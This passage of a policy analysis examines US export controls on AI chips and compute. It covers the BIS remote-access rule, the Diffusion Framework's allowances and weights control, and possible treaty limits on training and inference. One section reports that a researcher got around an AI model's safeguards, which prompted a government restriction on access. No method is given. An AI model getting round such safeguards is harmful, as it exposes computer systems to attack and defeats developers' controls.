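- whether the customer is a reseller, since indirect access counts too
- how much TPP the customer can use, across every linked site
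- whether the work qualifies for an exemption.

The exporter has a harder job because it has to ask all this about its customer's customers. A server maker in Taiwan that sells to a cloud company in Spain may have no direct contact with the people who will use the machines. It can ask the cloud company for a written promise, but that company may not know its future customers either.

To apply the exemption for systems that recommend products or posts, a provider also has to know what its customer is using the chips for. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could plausibly use many thousands of chips for either recommendations or training a language model. The provider can see how many chips it has rented out and how much power they draw, but it usually can't see the customer's programs, and customers have good reasons to keep them private. BIS exempts recommendation systems because it doesn't consider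 them the same threat to national security, but the same chips can also do the work that BIS considers more dangerous.

In addition to these checks, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted to someone else. The rule has no minimum TPP total, so even one H100 needs a licence. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS can add other countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

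### Reactions to the rule

Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS therefore has to interpret "linked data centers" and decide on licences using wording it did not draft. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

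John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been using the loophole for years. China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

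AIAIAI.FYI reports that by 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The delayed business may come back if BIS grants licences, so the lasting loss could be much smaller.

SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, or more than a thousand times as many as the rule allows a Chinese company to rent without a licence. The estimate is rough, but if it is close, limiting rentals abroad will not by itself keep Chinese developers from training large models, because they may do more of the training at home. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train models in China and run them overseas, as one would expect when the rental limit restricts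 large training runs more than inference.

### What a capacity limit catches

A limit on capacity has advantages over the other two kinds of threshold. It can identify a dangerous concentration of chips, which a chip rating can't, and it doesn't rely on a developer's own count of operations, as a training threshold mostly does. A data centre's operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer before the customer starts work, and an inspector can check the number without seeing the model. The limit also covers a company that only runs a stolen or downloaded model, if it does so on a large enough scale.

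But the remote-access rule has the same gaps as 3A090, because it applies only to chips covered by that entry. A data centre in Thailand could buy any number of H20s for Chinese customers without triggering the rule, even though ten thousand of them would have almost twice the computing power that the rule treats as significant. Chinese chips in foreign data centres can also fall outside it.

A limit on capacity also restricts a rate, so it can be stricter on a small job than on a large one. A Chinese company that rented 7,000 H100s for one day would be far over the limit, although it could perform only 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If it rented 757 for a year, it would stay under the limit and could perform 9.5 × 10²⁴, about 40 times as many. BIS could fix this by limiting TPP multiplied by hours, but a customer could then rent an enormous cluster for a short time, which may be all it needs for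 inference. A few days could be enough to run thousands of attempts at a cyberattack.

Neither version would reveal whether the customer is training a model or using one, because a cluster's TPP is the same in both cases. A provider might guess from the traffic between servers, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in a regular rhythm, while copies of a finished model work mostly on their own. The guess is unreliable for reinforcement learning, because most of the chips may be generating attempts at a task, which looks like inference.

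BIS avoided this distinction by covering both training and running, which is probably the right choice for its stated purpose. A government worried about cyber-espionage has reason to care about a thousand copies of a capable model, even if someone else trained it. The drawback is that BIS has to use one number for two activities that need very different amounts of computing. At 12 million TPP, a Chinese company needs more than a year to train a model that meets the EU's threshold, but it can start running one right away.

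## Using both thresholds in one regime

The remote-access rule of November 2026 adds up chips and does not count the operations used to train a model. It also removed most of a regulation that had used both thresholds, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS issued the Framework in the last days of the Biden administration to manage how advanced AI spreads to other countries. The Framework required a licence for chips above a performance threshold and for the weights of models above a training-compute threshold. It also set chip allowances based on how much computing BIS expected the leading developers to need.

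### Who could buy chips

The Framework extended the licence requirement for chips under 3A090.a to the whole world, then relaxed it according to the buyer's country.

| Buyer based in | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The US or one of 18 listed partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer made certain promises |
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |
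| Anywhere else | A small quantity without a licence, larger quantities within an allowance |

The last group included most of the world's countries and 17 of the EU's 27 members. A buyer there could import chips with up to 26.9 million aggregate TPP a year without a licence. It needed a licence to import more, and BIS expected to approve applications until the country had used up its allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. After that, BIS would refuse further licences. BIS could double the allowance for a government that promised to protect the chips.

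A data-centre company could also apply for its own allowance. If it passed a security review, it could install chips totalling up to 633 million TPP in each country at the start of 2025, with the limit rising in steps to 5,064 million in 2027. These chips didn't count towards the country's allowance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

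Companies from the listed countries could get a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing in the listed countries and could put at most 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

The small-quantity exception had the same weakness as other per-customer limits. BIS planned to track how much of its allowance a country had used by adding up the TPP licensed for export there, so chips that needed no licence apparently wouldn't count. Thirty unrelated buyers could then have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than their country's three-year allowance.

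### What the allowances would have bought

In H100s, the country allowance comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, these chips perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 59 days.

| Allowance | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-quantity exception, one year's purchases | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 172 days | 4.7 years |
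| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 7 days | 73 days |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 6 days | 59 days |
| One country, doubled | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 3 days | 29 days |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 22 hours | 9 days |

BIS seems to have started from round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) cites a White House estimate of 1,700 chips for the small-quantity exception and gives 320,000 for the largest company allowance.

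The 59-day figure is based on a country putting every licensed chip into a single training run. If its largest developer had a fifth of them, the run would take 293 days. Newer chips would also take longer, because their speed at short bit lengths raises their TPP. The same allowance would cover about 14,100 of Nvidia's B300s, which would take 91 days to complete the run at 16 bits.

A buyer using only the small-quantity exception could pass 10²⁶ operations sooner than the table indicates, because the exception renewed every January. If it bought the full amount at the start of each year, it would take about two years and seven months.

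So the allowances didn't keep anyone below 10²⁶ operations. BIS wanted to keep other countries behind the leaders, and it set the company allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. The allowance for early 2026 was 1,899 million TPP, or 120,000 H100s, which suggests BIS thought the leading developers needed about that many in early 2025. That fits the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI had announced a few months earlier.

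The company allowance grew eightfold in two years. The compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years. If clusters grew at that rate too, a 12-month lag in early 2025 would have become 18 months by early 2027. The country allowance didn't grow. It equaled about 40% of a leading cluster in early 2025 by BIS's apparent estimate, and 16% a year later.

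### The control on model weights

Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporting them required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for any destination outside the listed partner countries. Companies from those countries could store their weights in most other places without a licence if they took specified security measures.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. It justified the strict licensing policy by pointing out that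 a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model.

BIS counted operations with the same formula, six per parameter per token, but it treated distillation very differently from the EU. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

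In the earlier distillation example, a parent model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train generates the data for a model with 30 billion parameters. The EU's count for the small model is 5.8 × 10²⁴, and BIS's would have been about 5.6 × 10²⁵. If the parent had taken 10²⁶ operations, every closed model distilled from it in this way would have been above BIS's threshold, even one small enough to run on a laptop. That would have closed the distillation gap but also put harmless small models under the same control as their parents.

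The threshold could rise as open models improved, since there is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download a better one. BIS exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model with the most efficient published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Once set, the threshold wasn't supposed to fall when methods improved.

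This exemption works badly if open developers become very efficient. Suppose the best open model was trained with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The exemption then covers only closed models that were already below the threshold, and a closed model trained inefficiently with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations stays under control even though a better open model is free to download. BIS's explanation of the rule describes the exemption as covering any closed model "less powerful" than the best open one, which would have avoided the problem, but the legal text compares training operations.

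BIS also exempted modified versions of published models unless the extra training exceeded a limit. The legal text set this limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number in the exemption above, whichever was higher. The explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

### How the chip rule supported the model rule

BIS used chips to extend its authority to models trained abroad. If a company outside the United States trained a closed model with 10²⁶ operations on chips covered by 3A090, American export law applied to the weights. A Polish company that trained such a model on H100s in Warsaw would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Brazil. If it had used H20s, which fall outside 3A090, this provision would not have applied.

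The promises that buyers in the listed countries had to make also linked the two rules. A buyer had to certify that it wouldn't rent out enough computing power for companies from outside those countries to train a model covered by 4E091. But the promise included no time period for measuring that computing power, and even 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in eight years.

BIS warned American cloud companies about a similar case, in which the American subsidiary of a company based outside the listed countries wanted to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company had to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the weights.

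The Framework placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet. A bank in India could have used the most advanced American model this way, even though regulators would probably have refused the developer a licence to give the bank the model's weights.

### Objections, non-enforcement and repeal

Morrison Foerster reported in January 2025 that chip and AI executives said the Framework would hold back the industry, and that EU officials feared it would limit the EU's access to chips. The EU had reason to complain, because the Framework let Germany buy chips freely but capped Poland's purchases.

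The industry's objection looks overstated for the smallest buyers, because 1,700 H100s a year is a lot for a company that isn't training leading models. It is more convincing for companies planning large data centres, because BIS set no allowances beyond 2027. A company building in Poland had no way to know whether it could replace or add chips later.

Exporters were supposed to comply with the Framework from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the Framework and told its officials not to enforce it, so nobody found out whether the allowances would have worked.

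The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described that rule as rescinding parts of the Framework. In the meantime, as Morrison Foerster explains, companies couldn't be sure whether they still had to follow parts of the Framework that repeated older guidance.

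The November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest. BIS kept an exception for companies that need controlled chips to develop or manufacture products, and kept its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### Naming a model instead of setting a threshold

While the Framework's status was unresolved, the government restricted access to two specific models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

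Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials feared attackers could use the model to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as narrow. In the demonstration the company reviewed, Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

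Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

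Even if BIS had been enforcing 4E091, it wouldn't have had this effect, because the entry covered weights but not remote use and exempted foreign employees of American companies. Mayer Brown considers the letter legally novel because Commerce treated a model itself as controlled technology and access over the internet as an export. Treating access as an export contradicted BIS's earlier advice, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The November rule on data centres relies on a more conventional argument, since it requires a licence for the hardware.

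A government that restricts a model by name can act on what the model does, without knowing how many operations went into training it. It can also act within hours, and the developer can't avoid the control by training slightly below a limit. But a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be restricted, and a competitor's equally capable model stays on sale. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, the letter removed only one source of that capability.

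The government had partly avoided this problem with the H20 in 2025. Its letter to Nvidia also covered any chip that matched the H20's bandwidth, so that bandwidth served as a threshold. A similar letter about a model would need a measure of what the model can do. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control with thresholds, using the control list's temporary category for new technology.

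Training compute would be a poor basis for that control if the worry is that people could bypass the safeguards, because a well-protected model and a badly protected one can take the same number of operations to train. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

Reddie sees the episode as part of a move from controlling things such as chips and weights to controlling who uses an AI system and for what. That approach works only if the developer still controls the model. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on servers the company controlled. If the weights had been public, a letter to Anthropic would have changed very little.

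### Four cases

Any regime that combines the two thresholds has to deal with four kinds of case. The examples below use 3A090 as the chip threshold and the EU's 10²⁵ operations as the training threshold. They assume that exporting the chips to their destination requires a licence and that the developer offers its model in Europe.

| | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Training below 10²⁵ operations |
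|---|---|---|
| **Chips covered by 3A090** | 10,000 H100s for a month: both rules apply | DeepSeek-V3, trained on 2,048 H800s: only the chip rule applies |
| **Chips outside 3A090** | 66,900 H20s for a month: only the training rule applies | A reasoning model trained and run on H20s: neither applies |

In the first case, the government can stop the sale of the chips, and if that fails, a regulator can require the developer to test the model. Only the testing rule applies if the developer is American and trains in the United States, because chips that stay in the country need no export licence.

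The chip rule came too late to restrict the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, because Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023. A limit on aggregate TPP would have had a better chance of restricting it. The cluster's 2,048 H800s had a combined rating of about 32 million TPP, which is more than the Framework's small-quantity exception allowed and nearly three times the current limit on rented computing.

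In the third case, the regulator learns about the run from the developer's notification, since no export licence draws attention to the cluster.

For the last case, suppose a reasoning model starts from V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and reinforcement learning doubles the total to 7.4 × 10²⁴, which is still below the EU's threshold. A company then runs the model on 1,000 servers with eight H20s each. If each server generates 5,700 tokens per second, as Ant Group's engineers measured with DeepSeek's R1, the company can generate about 490 billion tokens a day, enough for 49 million 10,000-token attempts at a problem.

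Neither threshold applies to this company, although the developer would still have the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models. The 8,000 chips have a combined rating of 18.9 million TPP, which is above the limit for rented computing, but that rule doesn't count H20s.

A government could lower the thresholds to cover this example. A density limit of 2.5 for chips like the H20 would cover the chip, and a training threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ would cover the model. Chipmakers and developers could then build products just below the new thresholds, and the rules would also cover a larger number of ordinary products. A government could instead name the product, as the US government did with the H20 in April 2025. Similarly, the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold. Officials can use either power only after they notice the problem.

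### Chips and developers beyond the law's reach

The four cases assume that the relevant government can enforce its rules, which is often untrue when a Chinese developer buys Chinese chips. CNAS estimated that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. A developer with a tenth of that output could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 75 days, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

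BIS claims authority over some of these chips because its rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. But it can't inspect a delivery from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre or easily punish either company. The EU's training rule doesn't apply if the developer offers the model only in China.

If the developer publishes the weights, people elsewhere can use the model anyway. The EU may then be able to claim that the developer has put it on the European market, but fining a company with no business in Europe would be difficult. The Framework wouldn't have helped, since 4E091 exempted published weights.

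For closed models, the Framework's authority depended on the developer using chips subject to US law. Refusing to sell American chips to a country limits its computing, but it also gives its developers a reason to switch to chips that carry no American conditions. Selling the chips lets the US government put some conditions on the models trained on them. For example, the January 2026 rule restricts to whom a Chinese cloud company can give weights trained on H200s. How well such conditions work depends on whether anyone can check what happens inside the data centre.

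### How fixed thresholds drift

If the two thresholds stay fixed, their effects change in different ways. The chip threshold leaves controlled countries further behind the market each year. If the fastest chip's TPP keeps doubling every 1.43 years and the H20 remains the best chip buyers there can get, today's 24-fold gap between the B300 and the H20 will grow to about a hundredfold in three years.

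A fixed training threshold covers a growing share of new models. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the largest runs keep doubling every six months from that level in 2025. They will reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations by 2028, and a developer using a sixty-fourth of the leaders' compute will still be covered. Faster chips also make 10²⁶ operations affordable for more companies.

More efficient training methods make both thresholds less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. It would fall below the American and European training-compute thresholds, and 10,000 H20s could train it in 72 days. The same chips would have needed more than five years to train it with 2025 methods.

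Over those three years, the chip rule would leave restricted countries further behind what other countries can buy, but it would do less to keep any particular capability from anyone. The training rule would cover more developers but miss more models with the abilities that worried its drafters in 2025. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead can leave the chip threshold unchanged for years. A government that wants to prevent a certain kind of attack would have to keep lowering both thresholds, and eventually it would be regulating ordinary computers.

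The Framework's thresholds and allowances would have changed at different rates. The chip thresholds and the country allowance were fixed, the company allowance rose on a schedule, and the threshold for weights could only go up. BIS planned to review the allowances every year with three other departments. The staged approach was meant to give governments time to understand each generation of models before it became widely available, not to stop last year's capabilities from spreading, which BIS considered impossible.

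### Pairing a total with a rate

The Framework paired an allowance for chips with a threshold for model weights. An international agreement could pair chip and training thresholds more directly by limiting both the total operations in a training run and the speed of the clusters that might carry it out. A limit on operations, the main trigger in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, defines which training runs are forbidden but doesn't help inspectors locate them.

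Countries could fix that by requiring operators to register every cluster above a certain speed. The two numbers then determine how long a secret run would take:

shortest time = limit on operations ÷ (limit on speed × utilisation).

With a training limit of 10²⁵ operations and registration from 12 million TPP, a developer using a single unregistered cluster would need at least 386 days at 16 bits to reach the limit. Inspectors who searched for hidden clusters once a year would have a fair chance of finding it in time. Under the two thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order, reaching the limit would take only 29 days, so inspections would have to be much more frequent.

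If better methods let developers reach the forbidden capability with 10²⁴ operations, the time needed would fall from 386 days to 39. Linking ten unregistered clusters would also cut it to 39 days. The countries would therefore have to review both limits together, because a lower limit on operations is easier to break in secret unless they lower the registration threshold too.

A stricter agreement could ban large clusters altogether. Anyone planning a forbidden run would have to build an illegal cluster first, and a building that draws many megawatts is hard to hide. But companies need large clusters to serve their customers, and a limit of 12 million TPP would shut down most of the big AI services. The countries would probably exempt clusters used for inference, but inspectors would then have to distinguish inference from training.

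Another possibility is to give each operator a budget for all computing, measured in TPP-hours. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations correspond to about 111 billion TPP-hours, or 7 million hours on an H100. A budget avoids having to distinguish the two uses, but it works better with a limit on speed. For example, an operator limited to 100 million TPP at any one time would need at least 46 days to use up that budget.

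None of these limits deals directly with a dangerous model that someone has already trained. An agreement would need a rule on inference for that, most obviously a limit on how many operations per second all copies of a model may perform in total. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion operations per token, so a limit of 10¹⁸ operations per second would let it generate 13.5 million tokens per second. That is enough to serve 270,000 people at once at 50 tokens per second each.

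Like a threshold on total use, this limit would do little to prevent crime, because a group running 3,000 cyberattack attempts at the same speed would use only about a ninetieth of the limit. A limit for each customer would work better, but only if the company running the model enforces it. It would also do nothing about people who run downloaded weights themselves.

The limit makes more sense for a developer that uses its own model to speed up AI research, a use that New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 also addresses. Such a developer might run a very large number of copies of the model in a few data centres that inspectors already know about.

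An inference rule would also need a suitable unit. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast chips generate answers, so their TPP would greatly overstate the number of operations they perform. A cluster's total memory bandwidth would be a better guide to how fast it can generate text, and inspectors could calculate it from the number and type of chips.

BIS has already collected similar information. Under the Framework, exporters using the advance-notice procedure had to report each chip's memory bandwidth and, if the chips were going into a cluster, the cluster's aggregate TPP. Officials were to look more closely at chips with more than 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, a quarter of the H20's. But exporters only had to give notice for chips that 3A090 covered, so this check didn't apply to the H20 either.
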